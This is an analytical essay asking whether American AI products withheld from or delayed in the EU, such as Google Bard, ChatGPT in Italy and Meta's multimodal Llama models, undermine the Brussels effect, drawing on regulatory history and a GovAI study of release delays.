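# AI products withheld from Europe as evidence against the Brussels effect

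## What the Brussels effect predicts, and what a withheld product could show

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU because of the size of its market, without any agreement by other states. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the name. A company must follow EU law when it sells to Europeans, and it often finds it cheaper to make one compliant product for the whole world than to make two. Since 2023, though, several American companies have launched AI products elsewhere and kept them out of Europe, at least for a while. Google did this with its chatbot Bard, Meta with its multimodal Llama models (which handle images, sound or video as well as text), and Apple with Apple Intelligence and then Siri AI. Critics of EU regulation take these cases as evidence that the Brussels effect does not hold for AI. Defenders reply that companies complain,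 wait and then comply.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Withholding here means not offering a product in the EU while offering it elsewhere. If the product later arrives in the EU, it was delayed. Leaving the market means ceasing to sell in the EU altogether, which Google, Meta and Apple have not done. Differentiation means selling one version in the EU and another elsewhere. The theory makes different predictions about these outcomes.

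### The laws and their reach

A company comes under EU law when it offers its product to people in the EU, even if its offices and servers are in California. The disputes over AI products involve three laws.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It requires companies to have a legal ground, such as consent, for every use of personal data, and it gives people rights over their data, including the right to demand its erasure. For an AI developer, this covers personal data in the training material and whatever users type into a chatbot. The highest fine is 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is more. The UK kept a similar law after leaving the EU.

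The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to gatekeepers, companies that the European Commission (the EU's executive) has designated for specific services. The usual test includes having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' products, and it must make certain functions of its phones and platforms work with competitors' products. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

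The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI outright, such as social scoring. It sets safety requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and it requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose information about them and do extra testing on those that pose the largest risks. The Act applies even to a provider outside the EU if people use its system's output in the EU (Almada and Radu, *The Brussels Side-Effect*, 2024). The maximum fine is 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned use and 3% for most other breaches. The Act's first provisions began to apply in February 2025, so nobody had to comply with it in 2023 or 2024.

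### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) first stated the theory. A shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (2014), sets out five conditions, and much of the argument here depends on how seriously one takes them as conditions.

The Brussels effect depends on the EU having a large market. Whether the market is large enough for a given company depends on how much it sells there compared with its sales at home and in third countries, and on the cost of adapting. In Bradford's example, an EU directive on scrap cars, which covers recyclable parts and toxic metals, had almost no effect on American carmakers because they sold virtually no cars in Europe. Korean and Japanese carmakers sold plenty there, and they adapted. Where adapting is expensive and other markets exist, Bradford expected producers to "forgo the EU market and divert trade elsewhere". So the theory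 allowed from early on for products being withheld from the EU.

The EU must also have regulatory capacity, meaning officials with the expertise to write and enforce rules and the power to punish or exclude companies that ignore them. And it must want strict rules, because a company that meets the strictest standard will usually satisfy the laxer ones too.

The rules must apply to targets that cannot easily move away. Capital can move easily. If the EU taxes financial trades, for example, traders can book them in another financial centre. Consumers mostly stay where they are, so a company must serve them on EU terms or not at all. Bradford wrote in 2014 that businesses "rarely" choose not to serve them.

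Those four conditions only let the EU regulate what foreign companies do in Europe. For the rules to spread, the product or conduct must also be hard to split by region, for legal, technical or economic reasons. In the de facto effect, companies then apply EU rules to products they sell outside the EU, though no law there requires it. Bradford expected a de jure effect to follow in some fields, as companies that have already paid to comply lobby their own governments to copy the EU rule so that local competitors face the same costs.

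A withheld AI product bears most directly on that "rarely", though how strongly is less clear. Bradford was writing about companies that give up the European market, and a phone maker that holds back one feature still sells the phone there. Critics can reasonably ask the theory to cover single features, but deciding whether to withhold a feature involves a different calculation from deciding whether to leave the market.

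### The 2022 forecast for AI

In August 2022, before ChatGPT's release and before any of the three cases, Charlotte Siegmann of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI applied the theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. In their account, a company decides whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the EU version elsewhere too. A de facto effect occurs only if the company does both.

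The second decision comes down to profits outside the EU. Selling the EU version everywhere is better when

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

where R₁ is what the EU version would earn outside the EU and R₂ what a separate version would earn there. V₁ and V₂ are the compliance costs that grow with sales of each version, F is the fixed cost of making the separate version comply with other countries' laws, and D is the cost of building and maintaining two products. The fixed cost of meeting EU law appears on neither side, because the company has already paid it in order to stay in Europe.

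Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect for parts of the AI Act. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, based on three rough estimates between 15% and 22%, and noted that large multinationals dominate the industry. The Commission had estimated that the Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and the highest estimate in a study it commissioned was 17%. Such an increase is noticeable but unlikely to drive a large company out of a market that size. They thought the effect most likely for medical devices and some software that manages workers, and least likely where markets are already regional, as with credit scoring and many government systems.

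This forecast depends heavily on the cost of differentiation. Some requirements force what Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking, a change so early in development that the company would have to maintain two separate technical systems. If a rule touched the initial training of a general-purpose model, for instance, two versions could mean training twice. A notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot is at the other extreme, since a company can show it only to Europeans. Outright bans should spread least, because the company can keep selling the banned product where it is legal.

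Siegmann and Anderljung looked mainly at buyers when they assessed the ability to leave the market. They argued that European consumers will not emigrate to escape an AI rule, though some businesses might move operations abroad. They discussed sellers under a separate heading, where they correctly anticipated that developers might delay EU launches, building for other markets first and taking on the cost of EU compliance later, or might avoid the EU. They said this would weaken the de facto effect by shrinking the European market.

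They expected less of a Brussels effect from the DMA, though they offered this only as a hypothesis, without the detailed analysis they gave the AI Act. Differentiation is often cheap under the DMA (a company can charge different prices in different jurisdictions, for example), and the conduct that the Act forbids can be very profitable, so a gatekeeper has good reason to continue it everywhere else. A gatekeeper that opens a feature to rivals only in Europe is therefore doing what they predicted. Mergers were the main exception, because the Commission can block a merger worldwide. They also suggested that the DMA and its sister law on online content, the Digital Services Act, might affect how large technology companies deploy AI in Europe more than the AI Act would.

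### A worked example

A hypothetical firm earns 80 a year outside the EU and 20 inside it. Complying with EU law costs 5. Making a second, non-compliant version for the rest of the world costs 4 more. If the firm sells the compliant version everywhere instead, it loses x outside the EU, because some customers there like that version less.

| Choice | Yearly result | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Comply worldwide | 100 − 5 − x = 95 − x | x is below 4 |
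| Sell two versions | 100 − 5 − 4 = 91 | x is above 4 |
| Stay out of the EU | 80 | never, at these costs |

Only the choice to comply worldwide produces a de facto effect. A firm with two versions follows EU law only in Europe. Staying out is the best choice only when the cost of compliance plus the smaller of x and 4 exceeds 20. If x is 4 or higher, compliance would have to cost more than 16, over three times the assumed figure. This is roughly why Bradford could write "rarely". The 80–20 split is fairly close to Siegmann and Anderljung's estimate for AI.

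One month out of the EU costs the firm a twelfth of 20, or about 1.7, and three months cost 5, as much as compliance. A firm that needs three months to find out what a regulator wants, or to finish its European version, therefore loses far less than the 11 it would lose by staying out for the year instead of selling two versions. So a short delay is weak evidence of which of the three choices the firm will end up making.

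The calculation is different for a single feature, because the caps on fines are shares of the company's worldwide turnover, whatever the offending product earns in Europe. Suppose the same firm has a turnover of 100 and adds a feature that brings in 0.2 a year from Europeans. A fine at the DMA's 10% cap would cost 10, so a 2% chance of that fine cancels out the feature's yearly European income. At the GDPR's 4% cap, the break-even chance is 5%. A firm can therefore withhold the feature and still find it well worth selling everything else in Europe.

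However, actual fines have stayed far below the caps. The Signal's *Dependencies have become liabilities* (2026) puts the EU's April 2025 fines on Meta and Apple at €700 million combined, well under 1% of either company's yearly turnover. A phone that lacks its most advertised feature may also sell worse, in which case 0.2 understates what the firm gives up.

### The critics, and the replies

The Pelican Institute, a free-market think tank in Louisiana, makes the critics' argument most bluntly. According to its *The European Union Bet on Regulation and Lost*, the EU bet that its market was so valuable that technology companies would adapt to whatever it demanded, and lost when Apple and Meta withheld products instead. The piece adds that this also hurts European businesses, which cannot build on a model that Meta does not offer them. It appeared within weeks of the two companies' announcements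 in the summer of 2024, before anyone could know whether the products would arrive later.

Other critics make narrower claims. Dirk Auer, director of competition policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), warned that forcing Apple and Google to open their AI assistants to rivals could backfire by leading companies to delay or withhold AI features in Europe (ICLE, *Dirk Auer Quoted in Meme Burn on EU AI Regulation*). According to Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (2025), Asress Gikay argued in 2024 that the AI Act over-regulates and will drive innovation out of Europe. Crum also cites Alex Engler, who in 2022 expected companies to vary a good deal in how well they could separate their EU operations from the rest. Engler's view is milder but may be harder to reconcile with the theory, because a company that separates its EU operations can keep all its European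 revenue without changing the product it sells elsewhere.

Some observers doubt that the companies ever meant to stay away. Axios' *Tech giants up ante by withholding products from EU*, from July 2024, described withholding as one of the companies' strongest means of resisting rules they dislike, but doubted that they would give up so large a market. Oona Lagercrantz, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reported that many European policymakers suspected a political motive, while the companies said that they were being prudent. Lagercrantz expected most of the companies to comply in the end. In the same article Věra Jourová, then an EU commissioner, defended the rules but accepted that products might come "one, two months, half a year later", a wait she thought worthwhile. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Illusion of Tech Exit* (2025) cites the precedent of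 Yahoo, which in 2000 scoffed at a French court's order to remove Nazi memorabilia from its site, then gave way under the threat of fines.

Bradford's position has moved. In a talk on the theory, Bradford gave the classic argument that very few global companies can do without the EU market, and that they must follow EU rules to trade there. Bradford was more guarded in an interview with the IT consultancy Sogeti, given after the Commission proposed loosening parts of the GDPR and the AI Act. In that interview, Bradford says the high point of Europe's regulatory leadership has passed. Bradford adds that companies already turn off some features in Europe to comply with EU law, that more of them may come to run separate regional versions, and that some might leave a market whose legal demands diverge too far from those elsewhere. Bradford's (2026) list of works in progress includes a paper with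 Eileen Li called "Regulating Tech Giants in the Shadow of Exit".

This partly concedes the critics' conclusion but not their explanation. Bradford denies that over-regulation is the main reason Europe lags in technology, and blames the decline in EU influence largely on politics, meaning pressure from Washington and doubts within Europe. American companies used to comply reluctantly, but now, Bradford told The Signal, they fight the rules with the White House's help. Applying the toughest standard worldwide used to be the easy option, but it can now get a company punished at home. In the invented example, that punishment raises x, which pushes a firm from one version to two but by itself gives it no reason to leave Europe.

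Almada and Radu, legal scholars at the European University Institute, see another limit, which would remain even if every company stayed and complied. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the AI Act on its power to regulate the single market and wrote it as a product safety law. Product safety law works by estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. That suits faulty machines better than harms to rights that are hard to measure, or many small harms that add up. Almada and Radu expect a limited Brussels effect, mostly for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, which smaller developers build on and cannot readily split by region. They worry that this would spread a template with thin protection for rights, which other countries and companies might then consider sufficient. On companies leaving, they say only that nothing prevents it in theory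 and that the market will probably tempt most large providers to stay.

### What to ask of each case

The first step is to identify which law was involved, and knowing where the product was withheld can help. If a company withholds it from both the UK and the EU, the GDPR is a plausible cause, because the UK has nearly the same law. If the product is available in the UK but not the EU, the DMA becomes more likely. In 2023 or 2024, a company could cite worry about future duties under the AI Act, but not a duty already in force.

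It also matters whether the product arrived later or the company kept it out for good. Bradford's "rarely" rules out lasting absence as a normal outcome. A delay of a few months fits the theory, and Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw it. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so a delay can outlast the product's useful life. A delay that long is closer to lasting absence, whatever the company calls it.

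If the product did arrive in Europe, it matters whether the company changed it first. An unchanged product may mean that the regulator was satisfied or that the company had overestimated the risk, but either way it contains no new European safeguard that could spread. A change counts as a de facto Brussels effect only if users elsewhere, say in the United States or India, also got it without any local law requiring it. If only Europeans got the change, the company has differentiated its product by market.

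Finally, a company's motive for withholding a product may be caution about the law, bargaining over it, or ordinary product reasons such as missing languages and staggered launches. A cautious company should release the product soon after the regulator answers its questions. A company that is bargaining has reason to publicise the absence and ask for changes in the rules. If the reasons are ordinary, countries with no comparable law should be waiting as well. None of these signs is decisive, and the motives can mix, since a company may be unsure what the law requires and still be glad to have its customers complain to Brussels. Companies also withhold products outside Europe. Axios reported that Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil in July 2024 after a dispute with privacy regulators there.

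## Google Bard in 2023, and how often models have reached Europe late

Bard is the earliest of the three cases. Google unveiled it in February 2023 as a competitor to OpenAI's ChatGPT, and by March people in the US and the UK could use it. Silicon Republic reported that in May Google moved Bard to a newer language model, PaLM 2, dropped the waiting list and opened it in more than 180 countries and territories. None of them was in the EU. Language support cannot explain the gap, because Bard worked in English and Google still left out Ireland. Gizmodo's *Google Delays Bard AI Launch in the EU Over Privacy Concerns* quotes a support page on which Google promised to add countries in a way consistent with "local regulations and our AI principles".

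Google then told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it would launch Bard there in the week of 12 June. On 13 June Politico reported that the launch would not go ahead as planned. Graham Doyle, the DPC's deputy commissioner, said that the DPC had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires a company to write one before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must cover what the company will do with the data and why, the risks to people, and how the company will reduce them. Doyle said the DPC had urgently asked for this information and had sent Google further questions.

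The GDPR rarely requires a regulator's permission before a launch, although Gizmodo described the DPC as deciding whether to permit Bard. A company normally does its own assessment and launches, and the regulator can order it to stop later. So Google chose to wait, but the DPC was publicly complaining about missing paperwork at the time, and Italy had pushed ChatGPT offline only that spring.

Bard opened in the EU on 13 July 2023, about four months after it first opened elsewhere, two months after the May expansion, and four weeks after the date Google had planned. Only the last four weeks of the delay can be attributed to the DPC's intervention. In the earlier months, Google may have been worried about the same law, or it may just have been testing a product that it had first opened in only two countries.

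Google made modest changes before launch. *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, quotes a DPC spokesperson who mentioned "increased transparency and changes to controls for users". People could find out how Google used their data, opt out of some uses, and decide whether Google saved or deleted their conversations. Google also agreed to carry out a review and report to the DPC three months after Bard launched in the EU.

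Neither the spokesperson's quoted remarks nor Akin's summary shows whether users outside the EU got the same controls, which is the test for a de facto effect. The theory doesn't settle the question either, because a privacy setting costs little to restrict to one region and little to offer everywhere, so the cost of keeping two versions hardly matters. The value of the conversations as training data might matter, since it gives Google some reason not to offer the opt-out where no law requires it. Bard is therefore decent evidence that Google would adjust a product to enter the EU, but it doesn't yet show that Google made the same adjustment elsewhere.

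### The same law in the UK

On 15 June, two days after Politico's story, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote to Google. The ICO (2023) asked for any impact assessments covering Bard or PaLM 2. It also asked for the sources of personal data in PaLM 2's training material, the filters that removed personal data from Bard's answers, the number of complaints from people in the UK, and any assessment of how likely children were to use the service. Google had until 6 July to reply. If it didn't, the ICO could consider issuing a formal notice, and ignoring such a notice is an offence.

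By then, Bard had been available in Britain for about three months. The two regulators were applying nearly the same law and asked for the same document in the same week, but the DPC asked before launch and the ICO afterwards. The text of the GDPR can't explain that difference, so some of it must come from how a regulator behaves or how a company expects it to behave.

The comparison also weakens the rule of thumb that if a product is available in the UK but not in the EU, the DMA is probably the reason. Bard fitted that pattern, but the dispute was about privacy, and the Commission had not designated any gatekeepers by July 2023.

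The ICO's questions concerned deeper parts of the technology than the changes announced for the EU launch. If a regulator had made Google remove some of the personal data and retrain PaLM 2, users elsewhere would probably have received the retrained model too, for the reason Siegmann and Anderljung gave in describing early forking.

### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had gone further than either regulator. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly told people what it did with their data, lacked a legal ground for training on it, and did not check users' ages to keep young children out. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the Garante set conditions for ChatGPT's return: a proper privacy notice, a stated legal ground for training, ways for people to object and to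 have false information corrected or erased, and age checks. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after about four weeks.

The changes OpenAI made that month differed in how far they reached.

| Change | Who got it |
|---|---|
| A notice explaining how OpenAI trains models on personal data | Everyone |
| A switch that turns off chat history and keeps those chats out of training | Everyone |
| A form for objecting to the use of one's data in training | People in Europe, including non-users |
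| A button to confirm one's age on returning to the service | People in Italy |

The chat-history switch looks like a good example of a de facto effect, since Americans got this new privacy control a few weeks after an Italian order. But Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the switch was not a response to the Italian ban and that the company had been working on it for months. A company has reasons to say that whether or not it is true. If it is true, the notice is the only measure that clearly spread beyond Europe, and OpenAI limited the more demanding measures to places where regulators wanted them.

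OpenAI has also kept a separate privacy policy for Europe. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected it for *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, in which they examined 3,463 sentence-level edits to the privacy documents of 11 AI providers. They concluded that product launches and regulatory action were the main causes of change, though regulation often took effect after a lag. They also cite a survey of 211 chatbot users, only 7% of whom had opted out of having their data used for training. If that is typical, a company loses little data by offering the opt-out worldwide, and its decision whether to do so may depend more on habit and legal caution than on money.

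According to Tao and colleagues, after OpenAI restored the service, the Garante found that the company had processed personal data through ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and had failed to inform users properly, and fined it €15 million. So a product's return to the market does not show that the regulator had no remaining objections.

### How common the delays are

Bard and ChatGPT made the news because people could not use them. Measuring how often that happens also requires counting the models that arrived on time. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Anderljung wrote the 2022 forecast with Siegmann, did this in its June 2026 paper *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. The paper covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It records whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the US, or never,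 and gives the most likely reason, judged from public sources.

| Compared with the US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay in getting the top-ranked model | 71 days, for one model's web app | None |

The top-ranked model was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks, while Europeans waited for the web app. European developers could build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the same day as Americans, so only the consumer service was late.

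GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases. The percentages imply about 41 for the EU and 26 for the UK, so a model that was late in both places apparently counts twice. The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause, though not necessarily the only one, in 56 of the 68 cases. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready, and the remaining three are in neither group.

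Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seemed to face more trouble than text models. GovAI attributes the gap between the EU and the UK to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how data protection law applies to language models, which fits the Bard case. Delays became less common over time, and GovAI suggests this was because companies grew more commercial and built up their compliance teams, while regulators made the rules clearer.

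These results are a problem for the simplest versions of both arguments. Regulation does keep models out of Europe, and more than a quarter of Meta's releases is a large share. But 89% of all releases reached the EU on time, and the trend ran against the prediction that companies would increasingly stay away. The other 11% includes both late arrivals and models that never came, and only the latter count against Bradford's "rarely". More importantly, the study measured only when models arrived. A model that arrived on time may have been changed everywhere to suit EU law, changed only in Europe, or not changed at all, so even a very low rate of delay wouldn't confirm a de facto effect.

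The causes are the softest part of the study. The researchers inferred them from public sources, and a company with an unfinished product may prefer to blame Brussels. The report had extensive feedback but no formal peer review. Each release counts once, whether it is a flagship or a minor variant. The sample also leaves out Apple and Elon Musk's xAI, whose Grok 3 was initially unavailable in Europe, according to MSPowerUser's *Why is xAI's new Grok 3 model not available in Europe?*

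Some of the coverage went further than the evidence. Markeviciute's article, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, opened with the claim that EU data protection rules are stalling AI adoption, but GovAI counted releases and did not measure adoption by people or businesses. In the same article, John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, argued more modestly that policymakers should consider possible delays when they design and apply AI rules.

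### Restrictions from Washington

In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that the four companies it studied had delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK. Some of the most powerful models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber, went only to selected organisations. GovAI also reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull Mythos and Fable, a model that had been widely available. It concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

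The American restriction concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it said it could not reliably comply, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Anthropic could not separate its users, so it applied one government's rule to all of them. This is the mechanism of the Brussels effect, except that the rule came from Washington.

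That report's title indicates that OpenAI kept the first release of a new model inside the US in late June 2026. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that GPT 5.6 would become widely available the next day, after the Trump administration had asked for a limited release. An observer in Paris that June could easily have blamed European authorities, rather than the US government, for the model's absence from Europe.

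Some absences since then are harder to classify. On 10 September 2026, Euronews published *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*. It filed the story under cybersecurity and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which suggests access for vetted institutions more than a late consumer launch.

### Releases under the AI Act

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release, but its study ended before the Act's duties for general-purpose models could be enforced. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The study therefore covers ten months in which companies had duties but faced no fines. GovAI's researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026,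 *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI*).

xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, the same month it took the name SpaceXAI, and Axios noted that the model was not yet available in the EU. cloudmagazin (2026) blamed the delay on the AI Act's requirements for especially capable models but gave no evidence. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives 14 July as the date the model entered the EU market, six days after its launch.

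That filing exists because the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. xAI dated it 8 July, the day Grok 4.5 launched elsewhere, so a missing summary did not hold the model back. Another duty under the Act, such as assessing serious risks, might have done so, or the reason might have been unrelated to law.

SpaceXAI's next model, Grok 4.6, came after enforcement had begun. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports its release on 12 August, and SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* (2026) gives the same date for the EU. If the threat of fines were keeping models out, one would expect the August model to be the late one. This is a weak test, though, because Grok 4.6 is a further-trained version of Grok 4.5, and the company had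 already done much of the work.

Besides selling one version everywhere, making a separate version for Europe or staying out, a company can sell in Europe and comply badly. A few days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found 39 public summaries of training data and counted 20 as still missing (AIAL, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab graded 38 of the 39, mostly at C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains. Among Chinese developers, the lab found a summary only from MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

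These summaries are still one of the better candidates for a de facto effect, because a company that publishes a document online for the Commission also makes it available to readers outside Europe. Those readers may not gain much, given the summaries' grades. California's own law on training-data disclosure also took effect in January 2026, so the effect can't be attributed entirely to EU rules.

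Smaller developers have reacted very little, at least in public. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, for explicit references to the Act in material created up to 2 September 2026, a month after enforcement began. Of more than 4.2 million pages describing models, datasets and applications, 1,394 (0.033%) had relevant references. Most of these contained a short statement claiming compliance or passing responsibility to the user, with little about how anyone had complied. Developers may do their legal work elsewhere or meet a requirement without naming the Act, so the small number of references does not prove that they ignore it.

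One of the few concrete changes was the retirement of two image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1. In a discussion that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote, the models' owner explained that it had retired them partly to tidy up its range and partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the AI Act. The owner did not limit the retirement to Europe. To the extent that the Act was the reason, EU law led the company to offer two fewer models worldwide.

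## Meta's multimodal Llama models from 2024

Meta released its multimodal Llama models to most of the world but withheld them from European developers. The models are open-weight, meaning developers can download them and run them on their own computers. This case supports the critics' argument better than Bard does, because Meta withheld the models as a stated policy and maintained it for several releases. Meta is also something of an outlier, since more than a quarter of its releases reached the EU late or never.

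### The plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts

In May 2024 Meta announced that it would train future models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, starting in June. It told Axios that it had sent people in the EU more than two billion notifications offering a way to opt out, or over four per inhabitant. It also said that it had briefed regulators months earlier and addressed the minimal feedback it received.

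Meta relied on a legal ground in the GDPR called legitimate interests. A company can use this ground instead of consent if it has a lawful purpose, needs the data to achieve it, and does not override the interests of the people concerned. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 European countries, arguing that Meta had to ask people first. Meta would get much less data if it had to ask, because few people change a default setting.

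In mid-June Meta paused the plan. Axios wrote that Meta had been ordered to pause, but Meta said it had been asked to, and the DPC publicly welcomed the pause as a decision Meta had made after talks. Nobody had ruled the plan unlawful. A couple of weeks later, privacy regulators from across the region sent Meta dozens of questions. In July Meta told Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama model in the coming months, "but not in the EU", because regulation there was unpredictable. Apple had made a similar announcement a month earlier.

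Meta's complaint was about the GDPR, not the AI Act. A Meta representative told Axios that European regulators were taking much longer than others to interpret existing law, and that Meta's products needed European data to reflect the region's terminology and culture. That need explains why a model might serve Europeans badly, but not why releasing it would be illegal. It also applies at least as much to text as to images, yet Meta released the text-only Llama 3.1 to Europeans that month.

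*Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave the simpler explanation that Meta wanted to avoid charges, bans or fines under privacy law. Images may well increase that risk because photographs often show people who did not post them and may not have an account.

### The same plan in Britain

Meta planned to release the multimodal model in the UK, whose data protection law is nearly the same as the EU's. The company told Axios that it did not see the same uncertainty there.

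The British regulator, the ICO, also asked Meta to pause its training plan in June 2024, and Meta did. In September Meta announced that it would go ahead in the UK with a simpler objection form. The ICO said that it would monitor the training and stressed that it had not approved it. Meta made the equivalent announcement for the EU in April 2025, so it waited three months in the UK and ten in the EU with much the same plan.

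This is good evidence that the GDPR's rules on using data did not by themselves require the longer wait. It is weaker evidence about the regulators' attitude, because the EU and UK laws differ in who decides. The DPC is Meta's lead regulator in the EU, but other national authorities can object to its decisions. In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which includes all of these authorities, for a common opinion on AI models, and the board gave one in December. The UK left that system when it left the EU. So part of what looks like slow enforcement comes from procedures in the EU's version of the law.

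The EU had enough regulatory capacity, in Bradford's sense, to make Meta stop. Meta complained about how long it took to get an answer, which isn't part of Bradford's condition.

### What Meta withheld, and from whom

Meta released Llama 3.2, its first Llama models that could read images, on 25 September 2024, the date on its *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). It put the European exclusion in a use policy separate from the licence. The Llama 4 version of the clause, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, withholds the licence for multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, but exempts end users of products that contain the models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* lists this limitation for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4, although The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models* called it new.

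The same clause had different effects in the three releases. Llama 3.2 included two small text-only models that Europeans could use freely. Llama 3.3 was text-only, so the clause did not restrict it. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* explained that both Llama 4 models Meta released, Scout and Maverick, handled images as well as text. The clause therefore excluded European developers from the whole generation.

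Meta's FAQ says that companies outside the EU can offer Europeans products built on its multimodal Llama models. The July 2024 announcement had suggested stricter terms, and Axios had expected that these companies might be unable to do so.

| Hypothetical user | May build with the multimodal models? | May use a finished product? |
|---|---|---|
| Software company based in Berlin | No | Yes |
| Boston company selling to customers in Lyon | Yes, and may sell the result in the EU | Yes |
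| That company's engineer in Dublin | Only for the employer | Yes |
| American subsidiary of a Munich company | Yes, without the parent's involvement | Yes |
| Student living in Lisbon | No | Yes |

Suppose the Berlin and Boston companies both want to sell a tool that reads scanned invoices to a business in Lyon. The Boston company can download the larger Llama 3.2 model, adapt it and sell the tool. The Berlin company would have to pay for a closed model, combine a text-only Llama with separate text-recognition software, or use a rival open-weight model such as Mistral's Pixtral or Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, both released at about the same time. The customer in Lyon loses little, because it can buy the American tool. The restriction mainly hurts the Berlin company, which now competes in its home market with a foreign company that has more models to choose from.

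So the Pelican Institute was right that European businesses would suffer, though available substitutes limited the damage. Meta gave up very little. Llama is free for nearly all developers (only companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence), so Meta lost hardly any fees. Nor did it have to build a second model for Europe. Everyone else got the same files, and excluding Europe took little more than writing a paragraph. Meta's advertising business in Europe carried on as before, so its decision to withhold a free product does not show that it would give up European revenue.

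The clause also fits the stated reason poorly. The GDPR protects people in the EU whichever company uses their data. If a Llama model has memorised facts about a woman in Lyon, a product built on it in Boston can reveal them as easily as one built in Berlin. Meta may have reduced its own legal exposure by no longer licensing the model to companies in the EU, but this did little to protect her.

A developer waiting for an answer on its training data had some reason not to release the weights. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interests could justify training, depending on the circumstances. But it also warned that unlawful training could make later use of the model unlawful, unless the developer had made the model anonymous.

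Meta was also bargaining. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, and Daniel Ek of Spotify argued in a joint article that fragmented regulation was holding back open-source AI in Europe. On 19 September, six days before the release of Llama 3.2, Meta, Spotify, Ericsson and others signed an open letter calling for quicker and more consistent decisions on training with European data. The exclusion gave European software companies a reason to want those decisions too.

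In a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, one contributor wrote that Llama 4 should not be called open source because it excluded Europeans. By that standard, Meta had been claiming credit for openness it did not offer, regardless of its dispute with EU regulators.

### What happened when the regulators answered

Regulators and courts largely resolved the uncertainty about training in the spring of 2025. If that uncertainty was the obstacle, the exclusion should have ended then.

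| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March | Meta announces its assistant, Meta AI, for 41 European countries |
| 5 April | Meta releases Llama 4, with the EU exclusion |
| 14 April | Meta announces that it will train on EU adults' public posts and their conversations with Meta AI |
| 21 May | The DPC publishes its position and does not block the training |
| 23 May | A court in Cologne refuses to stop the training |
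| 27 May | The training begins |

Meta AI had been available in the US since September 2023 and had reached the UK in October 2024. The first European version offered only text chat and lacked the image tools that Americans had, so Meta had differentiated its product. Meta said it had not trained the model behind this version on data from its EU users. Meta could evidently offer Europeans a useful assistant, at least a text-only one, without settling the dispute over their posts.

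The DPC's statement described changes Meta had made on the DPC's recommendation, including clearer notices, an easier objection form, a longer notice period, and measures to remove identifying details from the training data and to filter the model's output. The DPC also required a report in October on how well these safeguards worked. It was careful not to present any of this as a general approval.

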